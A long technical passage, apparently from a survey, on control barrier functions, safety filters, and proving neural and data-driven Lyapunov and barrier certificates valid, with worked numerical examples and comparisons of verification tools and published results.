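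Agrawal and Sreenath (2017), in *Discrete Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Control of Discrete Systems*, extended the idea to systems that move in steps. A common form of the discrete condition is

h(x_{t+1}) ≥ (1 − α) h(x_t), with α now a number between 0 and 1.

At α = 0.5, the agent may use at most half of its remaining margin in one step. After t steps, h is at least (1 − α)ᵗ times its starting value, so h never becomes negative if the agent started in the set.

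A safety filter enforces the condition. The agent's policy proposes an action u_prop, and the filter solves a small optimisation problem:

minimise |u − u_prop|² over u, subject to the barrier condition.

So a safe proposal passes unchanged, and an unsafe one gives way to the nearest safe action. In continuous time the condition is linear in u, which makes this a quadratic program, a type of problem that computers solve very quickly. With a single barrier and no limits on u there is even a formula. Write the condition as a + b · u ≥ 0, where a = ∇h · f + α(h) and b = ∇h · g. If u_prop violates it, the filter's output is

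u = u_prop − (a + b · u_prop) b / |b|².

The discrete-time problem is harder because the constraint need not be convex, so a solver may miss the nearest safe action, as Cosner, Culbertson and colleagues (2023) note in *Robust Safety under Stochastic Uncertainty with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions*. Using the continuous-time version does not really avoid the issue. *Practical Considerations for Discrete-Time Implementations of Continuous-Time Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2024) points out that most implementations solve the program at separate instants, with delays for computing and communication, and that the continuous-time proof does not cover the gaps between those instants.

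A safety filter is useful during the warm-up period because its guarantee does not depend on the source of the proposed actions, which can be random or come from a policy trained on a worthless penalty.

### A filter with numbers

Take an agent on a line whose next position is

x_{t+1} = x_t + u + w, with |w| ≤ 0.1.

Here x_t + u is the model's prediction and w is its error. The safe set is |x| ≤ 1, so let h = 1 − |x|. At x = 0.8 the margin is h = 0.2, and with α = 0.5 the next margin must be at least 0.1 for every possible w. That means |0.8 + u + w| ≤ 0.9 even when w = 0.1, so u can be at most 0. If the agent proposes u = 0.3, the filter reduces it to 0.

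If the error bound doubles to 0.2, the same calculation gives u ≤ −0.1, so the agent has to back away from the edge. The filter requires this even if the true system is the same and the designer only knows less about it.

For a general error bound e, the condition at α = 0.5 is |x + u| ≤ 0.5 + 0.5|x| − e.

| Error bound e | Largest u at x = 0.8 | Largest \|x\| at which the agent may stand still |
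|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.9 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 0.2 | −0.1 | 0.6 |

The last column matters for attainable utility preservation, which compares every action with the no-op. In the outer part of the safe set, the filter blocks the no-op, so the agent cannot learn its value by trying it there.

Some of the caution comes from α rather than from the error. With α = 1, the filter only requires the next state to be safe. At x = 0.8 with e = 0.1, it would then allow u up to 0.1. A smaller α makes the agent slow down earlier.

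*Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees* (2025) gives a general bound on how far the true system can leave the safe set when the designer trusts the model and leaves out the margin. If h changes by at most L per unit of distance, and the barrier condition also holds for the model outside the safe set, the true system stays in the larger set h ≥ −Le/α. Here L = 1, so with e = 0.1 the bound is h ≥ −0.2, or |x| ≤ 1.2. That may be acceptable if the real hazard begins at |x| = 1.5, but not if it begins at |x| = 1.

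The margin can also shrink as the agent learns. *Robust Adaptive Discrete-Time Control Barrier Certificate* (2025) builds barriers that depend on the current estimate of the model's parameters and on a bound on that estimate's error. In the example, cutting e from 0.1 to 0.05 would let the agent move 0.05 closer to the edge. The filter's guarantee holds only if |w| ≤ e.

### When the disturbance is random

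Some disturbances have no hard limit. Gaussian noise will occasionally be large enough to throw the agent out of any bounded set, so no filter can satisfy the worst-case condition. Prajna's thesis replaces it with a condition on averages. In discrete time, we look for a function B that is never negative and satisfies

B(x) ≤ p at every initial state,
B(x) ≥ 1 at every unsafe state,
E[B(x_{t+1}) | x_t] ≤ B(x_t).

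A supermartingale is a quantity whose expected next value never exceeds its current value. Under these conditions, the probability of ever reaching the unsafe set is at most p. If each run stops when B first reaches 1, the average of B at the stopping time is no higher than at the start, so it is at most p. B is at least 1 in the runs that reached 1 and at least 0 in the others, so at most a fraction p of runs can have reached 1.

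This probability is over the random disturbances along a trajectory, with the dynamics, the policy and the noise distribution all fixed. If p = 0.01 and we restarted the same system many times with fresh noise, at most about one run in a hundred would reach the unsafe set. The probability doesn't account for errors in the model. If a learned model errs by 0.1 in the same direction at every step, the errors don't average out, and the real system might reach the unsafe set in every run. If the model's assumptions fail with probability at most δ, the overall probability of reaching the unsafe set is at most p + δ.

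The supermartingale condition is also hard to meet. *Verification of Switched Stochastic Systems via Barrier Certificates* (2021) notes that the condition assumes a kind of stability and that a suitable B may not exist. The usual relaxation lets B rise by up to c per step on average. *Temporal Logic Verification of Stochastic Systems Using Barrier Certificates* (2018) applies it in discrete time. The bound on the probability of reaching the unsafe set within T steps is then p + cT. For the 1.1 million steps that the SafeLife agent spent without a penalty, keeping cT under 1% requires c below about nine in a billion.

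Cosner and colleagues study what happens when the barrier condition holds only on average, E[h(x_{t+1})] ≥ (1 − α)h(x_t). If h is never larger than M, their bound on the probability of leaving the safe set within K steps becomes

1 − (h(x₀)/M) (1 − α)ᴷ.

With α = 0.5, an agent that starts as deep in the set as possible has an upper bound on its probability of leaving of 50% within one step and 97% within five. The same α guaranteed that the agent stayed in the set in the worked example, where the condition held for every possible w. They add that a system with unbounded noise will eventually leave any bounded set, so only guarantees over a finite time make sense.

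*Almost-Sure Safety Guarantees of Stochastic Zero-Control Barrier Functions Do Not Hold* (Clark and Fan, 2023) uses a toy example to show that a theorem published in 2021, which guaranteed safety with probability one in continuous time, is false. It also gives a different proof for a related type of barrier that grows without limit at the boundary, and discusses the role of unlimited control strength in that proof.

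### Searching for a barrier

Sum-of-squares programming can search for barriers as well as Lyapunov functions. Suppose the dynamics are polynomial, the initial states are those with g₀(x) ≥ 0 and the unsafe states those with g_u(x) ≥ 0, for polynomials g₀ and g_u. Prajna writes B as a polynomial with unknown coefficients, picks a small ε > 0, and asks the solver to make

−B − σ₀g₀,
B − ε − σ_u g_u,
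−∇B · f

and the multipliers σ₀ and σ_u all sums of squares. As in the search for a Lyapunov function, the multipliers make the first two conditions bind only where they are needed, here on the initial and the unsafe states. No two unknowns multiply each other here, so a single convex program does the whole search, without the alternation that enlarging a region of attraction needed.

This condition is restrictive because it does not allow B to increase anywhere. To constrain B only near B = 0, one replaces −∇B · f with −∇B · f − ε − λB, where λ is another unknown polynomial. Because λ multiplies B and both are unknown, the solver has to alternate between them, but this can strengthen the result considerably. In one of Prajna's examples, the goal is to prove that a coordinate of a three-variable system never exceeds 5 in size, given a controller that switches on and off and a disturbance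 of size up to 1. With λ = 0, the proof covers only disturbances up to 0.005. Fixing that B and solving for the multipliers raises the limit to 0.625, and searching for B once more raises it to 1.

Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour (2026) recall in *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* that every safe discrete-time system has a barrier certificate. For a fixed policy, one can set B to −1 at every state the system can reach and to 1 everywhere else. But writing down this B requires knowing the reachable states, which was the original problem, and a polynomial of limited degree may approximate it poorly. Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025) add in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* that a sum-of-squares search typically needs a careful choice of monomials, which is one reason for the interest in neural networks as barriers.

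### When no action is safe enough

*Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says the main difficulty is constructing a valid control barrier function when actions are limited, since using one is comparatively easy. A function h that describes only the hazard may not be a valid barrier. Suppose a robot is driving towards a wall at distance d with speed v, that it can brake at no more than 2 m/s², and that h = d. At 4 m/s the robot needs 4 metres to stop, so if the wall is 3 metres away, a crash is certain even though h is positive. *Safety on the Fly* (2024) distinguishes states that have already failed from states where failure is inevitable, and a valid barrier has to exclude both.

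The candidate h = d has another problem. Its rate of change is −v, which does not contain the braking force, so the filter cannot change that rate immediately by choosing a different force. Ames and colleagues handle such cases with conditions on higher derivatives of h. A simpler solution here is to subtract the stopping distance and use h = d − v²/4. This h stays constant under full braking, so at least one action always satisfies the condition.

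If the candidate is not valid, the agent will eventually reach a state where no available action satisfies the constraint, and the filter's quadratic program will have no solution. Model error can cause this, as in the example of the agent on the line. At x = 1, the agent must move back by at least e to be sure of staying inside. If e = 0.1 and it can move at most 0.05 per step, it has no admissible action anywhere beyond |x| = 0.9. Changing h would not produce a valid certificate, because when the error can exceed the agent's largest move, repeated errors in the same direction would push it out of any bounded set.

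*How to Train Your Neural Control Barrier Function* (2023) reports that people often ignore input limits when they use control barrier functions. A programmer can keep the software running by allowing small violations of the barrier condition, but the proof of safety then no longer applies. For linear systems with linear safety limits, *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) derives checks that the filter's optimization problem will have a solution throughout a region. No comparably simple test exists for nonlinear systems in general.

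A more widely applicable remedy is to build the barrier function from a backup policy. Let ρ(x) measure the distance to the hazard, and let h(x) be the smallest value ρ would take if the agent switched to the backup policy at x and kept to it. Ames and colleagues give mild conditions under which this h is a valid control barrier function. The backup action always satisfies the constraint and stays within the actuator limits. For the robot and the wall, with full braking as the backup, the formula gives exactly d − v²/4. In more complicated systems, computing h and its gradient requires simulating the backup policy from each state, and a weak or poorly chosen backup policy yields a small safe set.

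### Safe but stuck

A filter that keeps the system safe can still prevent it from completing its task. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) considers controllers that, without a filter, would bring the system to its goal from any starting state. With the filter added, the system can come to rest in the wrong place, circle forever or drift off to infinity. For example, when a robot's goal is directly behind an obstacle, the controller keeps commanding it to move forward, and the filter keeps replacing that command with the nearest safe action, which is to stop.

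Ames and colleagues add a Lyapunov condition to the quadratic program to draw the system towards its goal. Since the two conditions can conflict, they penalize violations of the Lyapunov condition rather than forbid them, and keep the barrier condition strict. The agent then stays safe as long as the program has a solution, but it is no longer guaranteed to return to rest, as it would be within a region of attraction.

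## Training neural certificates and proving them valid

Sum-of-squares programming finds a certificate together with its proof, which is valid apart from rounding errors in the solver. But it requires dynamics that are polynomial or can be converted to polynomials. A neural network can serve as a Lyapunov function or a barrier for almost any dynamics, and it can be trained with ordinary gradient descent. Training doesn't prove that the network is a valid certificate, so a separate program usually has to supply the proof. In most work so far, this program limits the size of the system that can be certified.

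### Between the training points

To train a network as a Lyapunov function V, one samples states, computes V and V̇ at each, and penalizes the network wherever V̇ is not negative. Once the penalty reaches zero, V̇ is negative at every sampled state, but forward invariance requires this at every state in the region.

Take the cubic system dx/dt = −x + x³ again, with training points 0.1 apart, at 0, ±0.1, ±0.2 and so on. Suppose training produces

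V = x² + 0.01 sin²(10πx).

The added term and its slope are both zero at every training point, so V and V̇ have the same values there as they would for x², which is a valid certificate for this system. Between the points, V has ripples up to 0.01 high, which make it rise in places where it should fall. As the system moves from 0.09 to 0.056 on its way to rest, for example, V rises from about 0.009 to about 0.013. This system converges anyway, so the ripples only invalidate the proof. But training could miss a real escape route between two training points in the same way.

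Checking V̇ on a finer grid proves that it is negative between the grid points only if there is also a bound on how quickly V̇ can change. If V̇ changes by at most L per unit of distance and every state is within r of a training point, then V̇ < −Lr at the training points implies V̇ < 0 everywhere. This condition can't be met near the resting state, where V̇ goes to zero. The method also needs many points. *Region of Attraction Estimate Learning and Verification for Nonlinear Systems* (Bechihi and Kapnopoulos, 2025) trains on a 50 × 50 grid in two dimensions, which is 2,500 points. With 50 points per axis, a six-dimensional grid has 15.6 billion.

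### The learner–verifier loop

The standard remedy is counterexample-guided inductive synthesis, a method that computer scientists first developed for writing programs automatically. Abate (2025), in *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems*, describes it as a loop between a learner, which trains on samples, and a verifier, which uses the full equations of the model:

1. Sample states and train the network on the violations among them.
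2. Run the verifier over the whole region to look for a state that violates a condition.
3. If the verifier proves that no such state exists, stop. The certificate is valid.
4. Otherwise add the violating state to the training set and return to step 1.

Nothing guarantees that the loop ends. The network may be too small to represent any valid certificate, fixing one violation may create another, and the verifier may run out of time. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues, 2026) reports running FOSSIL, a software tool that implements the loop, ten times on each of 13 systems. On four of them, with up to nine dimensions, FOSSIL always finished in one cycle. On an eight-dimensional linear system, it succeeded in eight of ten runs and took 17 cycles on average, each with up to 1,000 training passes.

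Training can fail without a good initial guess. Li and colleagues, who train a controller and a Lyapunov function together, ran the loop from scratch on a four-dimensional cart-pole (a cart balancing a pole) and a six-dimensional quadrotor, and every run failed. They explain that counterexamples then accumulate faster than training can remove them.

Bechihi and Kapnopoulos avoid the problem by shrinking the region instead of retraining. Their candidate is

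V(x) = (φ(x) − φ(0))² + xᵀPx,

where φ is a network with one hidden layer of 512 neurons and P is a positive definite matrix. This V is zero at rest and positive elsewhere whatever the weights are, so only V̇ is left to check. Training maximizes the number of grid points at which V̇ is negative both there and at every grid point with a lower V. The verifier then checks a small square around each of these points. If a square fails, Bechihi and Kapnopoulos discard that point and all points with a higher V. This always ends, and the counterexamples they found were all at the edge of the region, so it cost them little. They tested it on two systems, both two-dimensional.

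### Solvers for real arithmetic

One kind of verifier is a satisfiability solver for real arithmetic. The user gives it a statement such as "some state in the region has V̇ ≥ 0", and the solver tries to find such a state or prove that none exists. Ren, Xue and colleagues (2025) explain in *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* that the strength of the guarantee depends on the solver. Z3 can decide such statements exactly if everything in them is polynomial. dReal is the usual choice for statements with sines or exponentials, and it allows a small numerical tolerance δ. If dReal reports that no violation exists, that is a proof, but a violation it reports may exist only within the tolerance.

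dReal works with intervals. For the cubic system and V = x², we have V̇ = −2x² + 2x⁴. If x is between 0.4 and 0.6, the first term is between −0.72 and −0.32 and the second is between 0.05 and 0.26, so V̇ is at most −0.06. One calculation has covered infinitely many states. Between 0.1 and 0.9, the same arithmetic gives an upper bound of 1.29, which settles nothing, although V̇ is in fact negative throughout. The solver then splits the interval and tries each part separately.

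Splitting never helps at the resting state, because on an interval from 0 to w the bound is 0 + 2w⁴, which is positive however small w is. This is why dReal tends to return false counterexamples near the origin. Liu and colleagues deal with this in their tool LyZNet by proving stability near the origin separately, from the linear approximation and a bound on its error. Bechihi and Kapnopoulos choose P to cancel the network's quadratic part near the origin. This leaves a plain quadratic there whose rate of decrease they know, and they derive a ball in which V must fall.

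Li and colleagues leave a small level set out of the proof and verify V̇ < 0 only in the band c₁ ≤ V ≤ c₂. They also check that trajectories cannot leave through the edge of the training region. The sets V ≤ c₁ and V ≤ c₂ are then both forward invariant, and every trajectory that starts in the larger one enters the smaller one in finite time. This is weaker than convergence, but it is enough if the agent counts as having returned once it is close enough to rest.

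### Exact tests for ReLU networks

A ReLU network is built from the function max(0, z), so it is linear on each of a finite number of pieces. On a single piece, a barrier h is just w · x + b, and its gradient is the constant vector w. Ren and colleagues prove that the set {h ≥ 0} is forward invariant exactly when

w · f(x) ≥ 0

at every boundary point of every piece that the boundary runs through (ignoring pieces that it only touches at a corner or along an edge). They assume that the function is zero only on the boundary of the set. The inequality need not be strict here, because a linear piece that crosses zero cannot flatten out there, as x³ did in Prajna's counterexample.

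The test begins with one state where h is positive and one where it is negative, and repeatedly halves the segment between them until it finds a piece on the boundary. It then moves across shared faces to neighbouring boundary pieces until it has visited them all, which works if the boundary is connected. On each piece it minimises w · f(x), and a negative value disproves the certificate. If f is linear, the minimum is easy to compute exactly, and nonnegative minima on every piece complete the proof. If f is nonlinear, the optimiser may miss the true minimum, so Ren and colleagues use dReal for the final proof.

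They tested 24 trained barriers on systems with two to six dimensions and determined whether each one was valid. Seven were not, so training loss is a poor guide to validity. Running time rises steeply with network size. On a four-dimensional linear system, going from 16 to 48 neurons in a single hidden layer multiplied it by about 1,000. On a six-dimensional system, going from two layers of 8 neurons to two layers of 12 multiplied it by about 90.

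### Bound propagation with branching

Bound propagation also computes bounds over a whole region, but it tracks how they depend on the state, which makes them tighter than plain intervals. Over a small region, it bounds each neuron's activation function between two straight lines. Passing these lines through the network layer by layer gives one linear function below the output and another above it. A linear function reaches its extremes at the corners of the region, so checking it takes little computation.

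Certificates need more than this, because the conditions involve the gradient of the network multiplied by the dynamics. Vertovec and colleagues extend the method to gradients and bound each product with a trick called the McCormick relaxation. If a is at least a₀ and b is at least b₀, then (a − a₀)(b − b₀) ≥ 0, and so

ab ≥ a₀b + ab₀ − a₀b₀.

The right side contains no product of two unknowns. The method also replaces the dynamics with a first-order Taylor expansion and a proven bound on the remainder. In each region, the check shows that the condition holds, shows that a counterexample exists, or is inconclusive because the bounds are too loose. If it is inconclusive, the program splits the region along its longest edge and tries again.

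Vertovec and colleagues proved control barrier functions valid on all six of their benchmarks, which have two to four dimensions. For two networks with two hidden layers of 64 neurons, the proofs took 1.7 and 5.8 seconds, compared with 635 and 1,820 seconds using dReal. The proof for a network with hidden layers of 128, 256 and 128 neurons took 145 seconds, and dReal timed out on it. These are good results for a machine with an old consumer graphics card, but the slowest proof took 36 minutes and required checking more than three million regions, for a network with only two 64-neuron layers.

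### Training on whole sets

If bounds over regions take this little compute, one can use them during training. Kranzlmüller and colleagues replace the training points with sets of states called zonotopes. A zonotope contains every point that can be reached by starting at a centre and adding a fixed list of vectors, each scaled by any number from −1 to 1. A linear layer maps one zonotope exactly to another. After a nonlinear layer, the program encloses the result in a slightly larger zonotope. The output is a range certain to contain the network's value at every state in the starting set.

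The loss has one term for each of the three conditions on a barrier B. It is zero only when the lower bound of B over the unsafe states is above zero, the upper bound of B over the initial states is at most zero, and the upper bound of Ḃ on the surface B = 0 is below zero. That surface moves with every training step, so the program finds it again each time by splitting the state space and discarding the parts where B cannot be zero. Because all the bounds are conservative, a loss of exactly zero proves that B meets the conditions, without a separate verifier.

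The method succeeded in all ten runs on each of the 13 benchmarks, with average times between 0.5 and 19 seconds on a 2020 laptop. It took 1.0 seconds on the eight-dimensional linear system, compared with 47.7 for FOSSIL. On a two-dimensional system with an exponential term, FOSSIL was faster, taking 0.1 seconds compared with 19.

The high-dimensional results are less impressive than they look because Kranzlmüller and colleagues used a single linear layer for every system with more than three dimensions. That layer computes w · x + b, so the barrier is a flat plane between the initial and the unsafe states. The certificate is valid, but the method only works when a flat plane is enough. When they tried networks with two hidden layers on a four-dimensional system, between 30% and 50% of the runs succeeded, depending on how finely the program enclosed the surface B = 0. Merging verification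 with training removes the need to alternate between two programs, but the loss may still never reach zero.

### Training the controller as well

In all of Li and colleagues' experiments, the network also has to learn the controller. The first stage of their method produces a rough V and a controller that mostly works, and the second runs the counterexample loop to repair V.

Much of the difficulty in the first stage is choosing which states to train on. The region of attraction they eventually found for the cart-pole fills less than 1% of the training box, so almost every randomly chosen state lies outside it. They therefore train V to solve Zubov's equation, which makes V close to 1 outside the region of attraction, and use V to choose the states. Gradient descent moves one batch of states to where V is below a threshold and another to where V is close to 1. They also enlarge the box during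 training so that it contains the states that converging trajectories pass through. When they sampled states at random instead, no run succeeded on the cart-pole or the six-dimensional quadrotor.

The training targets partly come from simulations as short as 0.01 seconds, and the network's own estimate is used for the rest of the trajectory. Q-learning builds its targets the same way, so early estimates of V can be just as wrong as the AUP agents' early Q-values. But a verifier checks V before anyone relies on it, and the AUP experiments had no such check.

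Li and colleagues extended α,β-CROWN, a bound-propagation verifier for neural networks, for the final proofs. In two dimensions it was much faster than dReal, taking 4 seconds instead of 11 hours for a Van der Pol system. The table gives the strongest evidence they obtained for systems of different sizes.

| System | Dimensions | Strongest evidence | Time for the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Pol | 2 | Full proof | 4 seconds |
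| Cart-pole | 4 | Full proof | 21 hours |
| Planar quadrotor | 6 | Gradient search found no violation; proof that one level set is forward invariant | 58 hours |
| Quadrotor in 3D | 12 | Over a million sampled trajectories converged | No proof |

All five training runs succeeded on each of these systems, but success means something different in each row. The cart-pole result is the most convincing, with a full proof and a region about 330 times as large as the previous best. The planar quadrotor's proof took 58 hours and covers only a very thin band around one level set, so it shows that the system stays inside but not that it returns to rest. For the 12-dimensional quadrotor, a longer gradient search often still found states where V rises, and in those cases V is not a valid Lyapunov function even if the controller flies well. Li and colleagues acknowledge that formal verification remains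 difficult in higher dimensions.

### What the proofs cover

These results concern different questions, which is easy to miss. The largest system listed for each group is the largest for which that group has a complete proof.

| Work | What the proof covers | Largest system |
|---|---|---|
| Bechihi and Kapnopoulos | Convergence under a fixed policy | 2 dimensions |
| Ren and colleagues | Forward invariance under a fixed policy | 6 dimensions |
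| Kranzlmüller and colleagues | Avoiding unsafe states under a fixed policy | 9 dimensions, with a flat barrier |
| Li and colleagues | Return to a small set under a learned controller | 4 dimensions |
| Vertovec and colleagues | A safe action exists in every state of the set | 4 dimensions |

A proof can also fail to apply to the actual system. Li and colleagues point out that two earlier methods for continuous-time systems did not ensure that the learned controller holds the system still at its target. The target was therefore not a resting state, so the convergence guarantee was unsound.

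All five groups start from known equations. The method of Vertovec and colleagues also accepts dynamics that are themselves a neural network, and then the proof is about that network. To carry it over to the real system, the verifier has to leave a margin for the model's error. Suppose the true rate of change differs from the model's by at most e. Then the true V̇ is at most the model's V̇ plus e times the size of ∇V. For the cubic system with V = x², this sum is negative when

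|x|(1 − x²) > e.

At e = 0.1, this holds for |x| from 0.11 to 0.94. The agent is still certain to return from 0.94, but only to within 0.11 of the resting state. If e is above 0.385, the inequality fails everywhere, so nothing can be certified. The error bound has to come from data. Some methods also replace the verifier with a statistical guarantee based on samples.

### When the policy changes

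An agent that is still learning keeps changing its policy, and each new policy generally needs its own proof. Proving every one from scratch is often impractical. At 21 hours per proof, checking the cart-pole policy after each of 1,000 updates would take almost two and a half years. Bechihi and Kapnopoulos leave real-time learning and verification during operation to future work.

Small updates may not need a new proof if the old one has slack. Suppose the action adds directly to dx/dt in the cubic system, and the new policy's action differs from the old one's by at most d in every state. The change has the same effect on V̇ as a model error of size d, so the old V still works wherever |x|(1 − x²) > e + d. With e = 0.1 and d = 0.1, the certified range shrinks from 0.11–0.94 to 0.21–0.87. An agent could make many small updates without calling the verifier, as long as together they keep the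 policy's distance from the last proven one within the slack. The slack probably won't be enough for a long training run.

Updating the model is less of a problem. If the proof covers every system within e of the old model, and the real system is one of them, refitting the model cannot invalidate the proof. If the new model is more accurate, the designer can rerun the verifier to certify a larger set.

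The control barrier functions that Vertovec and colleagues verify are not tied to one policy, so they avoid the problem with policy updates. But they do not guarantee that the agent can return to where it started.

To keep that guarantee, the agent can keep the last policy with a proof and switch to it before leaving that policy's certified set, while the verifier works on a newer policy. Once the new proof is finished, the agent may still have to wait to switch, because its current state may be in the old certified set but not in the new one. With a region of attraction, the old policy brings the system back near rest, and the agent can switch there if the new certified set contains the small set where the system ends up. A barrier certificate doesn't guarantee that the system will reach such a set, so the agent might have to wait indefinitely.

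## Certificates built from sampled data

The verifiers described so far need equations, either for the real system or for a model with a known error bound. An agent in an unfamiliar environment may have only a record of transitions, each consisting of a state, an action and the state that followed. Samari, Abate and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems*, survey two ways to get a certificate from such a record. The indirect way fits a model and certifies the model, but the error of a fitted nonlinear model is hard to quantify. The direct way works with the transitions themselves. This is possible because a Lyapunov condition only compares V at two successive states. If the agent was at x and then at x′, the designer can compute

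ΔV(x) = V(x′) − V(x)

without any formula for the dynamics. The record gives ΔV only at the states the agent visited, which leaves the same gaps as training a network on sampled states. Covering, scenario optimisation and conformal prediction each deal with those gaps differently, and their assumptions are not equally plausible for an agent that is still learning.

### Covering the region with a grid

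The covering method applies the grid check described earlier for neural certificates to recorded transitions. It needs a transition from every point of a grid with spacing τ, and a bound L, called a Lipschitz constant, on how much ΔV can change per unit of distance. In n dimensions, every state is within r = τ√n/2 of a grid point, so the stricter test at each point is

ΔV < −Lr,

and a point that passes certifies the whole cell around it. The conclusion is certain if the system has no randomness, the measurements are exact and L is correct.

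Suppose the designer sees only the transitions of the earlier cubic system, in steps of 0.1, with V = x². Between −1 and 1, the correct L is 0.4. A grid with τ = 0.1 has 21 points and a margin Lr of 0.02. The points from 0.4 to 0.9 and their mirror images pass, so V falls whenever |x| is between 0.35 and 0.95. V does not rise at the grid points closer to the resting state, so between them it can rise by at most 0.02 per step. An agent that starts within 0.95 of the resting state will therefore come within 0.38 of it and stay there. With τ = 0.01 and 201 points, the range of |x| in which V provably falls widens to 0.105–0.995.

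Designers rarely know L for ΔV itself. They are more likely to know bounds L_V and L_f on the slopes of V and the dynamics, which together give L ≤ L_V(L_f + 1). In this example, the bound is 2 × (1.2 + 1) = 4.4, eleven times the correct value, so the grid would have to be eleven times finer to prove the same result.

If L is estimated from the data, as the steepest slope of ΔV between neighbouring grid points, any error is on the unsafe side, because the steepest slope in a sample can never exceed the true maximum. In the example the estimate is about 0.3 instead of 0.4, which does no harm there. But suppose the real system has a sticky patch between 0.52 and 0.58, and that V rises by 0.01 at its centre. No grid point lies in the patch, so the data and the estimate don't change, and the test certifies the patch along with everything around it. Yet the agent can get stuck, because somewhere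 between 0.55 and 0.58 there is a state that it never leaves.

The correct constant would have prevented this mistake. ΔV rises from −0.038 at the edge of the patch to 0.01 at its centre, so L is at least 1.6, the margin is at least 0.08, and no grid point passes. Transitions can only show that a proposed L is too low, so evidence that it is high enough has to come from another source, such as a physical limit on acceleration.

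*Data-driven approximation of regions of attraction via an LP-based selection* (Khattabi, Tacchi-Bénard and colleagues, 2026) applies the bound to the dynamics rather than to ΔV. Each measurement of f confines its value at any other state to an interval that widens with distance, and the true value must lie in all of these intervals. A linear program then searches for a piecewise-linear V that decreases for every value of f still possible. This method certified just under half of the region for the Van der Pol variant mentioned earlier.

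If f has Lipschitz constant M, a measurement f_i constrains the direction of motion only within a distance of |f_i|/M, because beyond that the true f could be zero. So the data have to be densest where the system moves slowly. Khattabi, Tacchi-Bénard and Olaru (2025), in *Sequentially learning regions of attraction from data*, found that an earlier version of the method left a diagonal strip through the middle of a damped pendulum's state space uncertified, although the pendulum comes to rest from there too. They suspect that the slow motion in the strip was the cause. To fix this, they certify the outer part first and then run the method again on the rest, with finer cells and new data, so that each level set leads into the next. *Lyapunov-Based Iterative Learning of the Region of Attraction for Autonomous Systems* (2026) also joins several level sets, but of neural networks, and relies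 on Lipschitz continuity between the samples.

### Scenario optimisation

Scenario optimisation needs no Lipschitz constant. The designer chooses a probability distribution over the region, draws N independent states from it and records the transition from each. A convex program then fits a certificate with d adjustable parameters so that its condition holds at all N samples. A polynomial V with unknown coefficients is suitable, because ΔV is linear in the coefficients. Smith, Deglurkar and colleagues (2026), in *From Global to Local*, state how many samples are enough:

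N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/β) + d).

With confidence at least 1 − β, the condition then fails on at most a share ε of the region, as measured by the sampling distribution. For ε = 0.01, β = 10⁻⁶ and d = 20,

N ≥ 200 × (13.8 + 20) ≈ 6,760.

Higher confidence is cheap. Lowering β to 10⁻¹² adds only about 2,760 samples, whereas lowering ε to 0.001 multiplies N by ten.

To see why such a bound holds, suppose the designer fixed the certificate before sampling, and its condition fails on more than a share ε of the region. The chance that all N samples miss the failing states is less than (1 − ε)ᴺ, and 1,375 samples are enough to push this below 10⁻⁶. This argument doesn't directly cover a fitted certificate, because the program chose it to pass on these same samples. But at most d of the samples determine the solution of a convex program, and removing any other sample would leave the solution unchanged. The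 remaining samples still work as a test, and the d in the formula accounts for the ones that don't.

The state dimension does not appear in the formula, but it affects d. A full fourth-degree polynomial has 15 coefficients in two variables and 1,820 in twelve.

Training a neural network is not a convex program, so the formula does not apply. In *Data-Driven Neural Certificate Synthesis*, Rickard, Abate and Margellos (2025) instead count, after training, a set of samples that alone would have led the training algorithm to the same network. The smaller this set, the smaller the ε they can guarantee.

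### Failing states and escaping trajectories

ε = 0.01 refers to the share of states where the condition fails, not the chance that the agent escapes. Suppose the designer samples uniformly from a disc of radius 1 around the resting state, and the condition fails only in a thin ring between radius 0.5 and 0.51, where the dynamics push the agent outwards. The ring takes up 1% of the disc, but an agent that moves less than 0.01 per step cannot jump over it. No trajectory that starts beyond the ring can therefore reach the resting state, and those starting points make up 74% of the disc.

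Adding up the risk over the steps is one way to extend a bound on states to trajectories. If at any step the agent is at most c times as likely to be in any part of the region as a sampled state is, its chance of meeting a failing state within T steps is at most cTε. With c = 1, T = 100 and ε = 0.01, this bound is 1, so it guarantees nothing.

A Lipschitz constant L gives a much stronger result. If ΔV ≥ 0 at some state, then ΔV ≥ −Lr at every state within distance r, so the whole ball around that state fails the stricter test from the covering method. Scenario optimisation can limit the share of states that fail this test to ε. If every ball of radius r contains a share of states larger than ε, no state with ΔV ≥ 0 can exist, and the original condition holds everywhere with confidence 1 − β. This takes a lot of data, because the share of states in a small ball shrinks exponentially with dimension.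 When Rickard and colleagues reproduced a method of this kind on a two-dimensional model of an electric motor, it needed 257,149 samples for 99% confidence.

Their own method treats a whole trajectory as one sample. They draw a starting state at random, run the system for T steps and require the condition to hold at every step. ε then bounds the chance that a new trajectory from the same starting distribution breaks the condition. On the motor, 1,000 trajectories gave ε = 0.01 with 99% confidence. This method is far less demanding, but it permits one failure in a hundred runs, while the other method permits none.

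On an eight-dimensional linear system, 1,000 trajectories gave ε = 0.019 at β = 10⁻⁵. The guarantee covers only trajectories that start in a cube with sides of 0.2, which is about 2 × 10⁻¹¹ of the volume of the state space, whose sides are 4.4. On a two-dimensional system with 100-step trajectories, the average ε for a barrier certificate was 0.044. Checking whether the 1,000 trajectories were safe, without fitting a certificate, gave a tighter bound of 0.011. The certificate may still be useful because it provides a boundary at which an agent could switch to a backup policy.

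Smith and colleagues apply scenario optimisation to a 12-dimensional simulation in which one drone tries to overtake another. They draw pairs of nearby starting states, apply the same controls from both and record how far the two trajectories drift apart at each step. The largest gaps become margins for the safety check. They chose ε = 0.1 and β = 0.001, which gives N = 158 samples, and the computation took less than a second. This N seems too small because it corresponds to d = 1, a single margin at a single step, while the certificate relies on the margins at all 30 steps of a rollout. Counting 30 parameters would raise N to about 740. They also point out that ε refers to the sampling distribution, not to the states the drone meets while racing.

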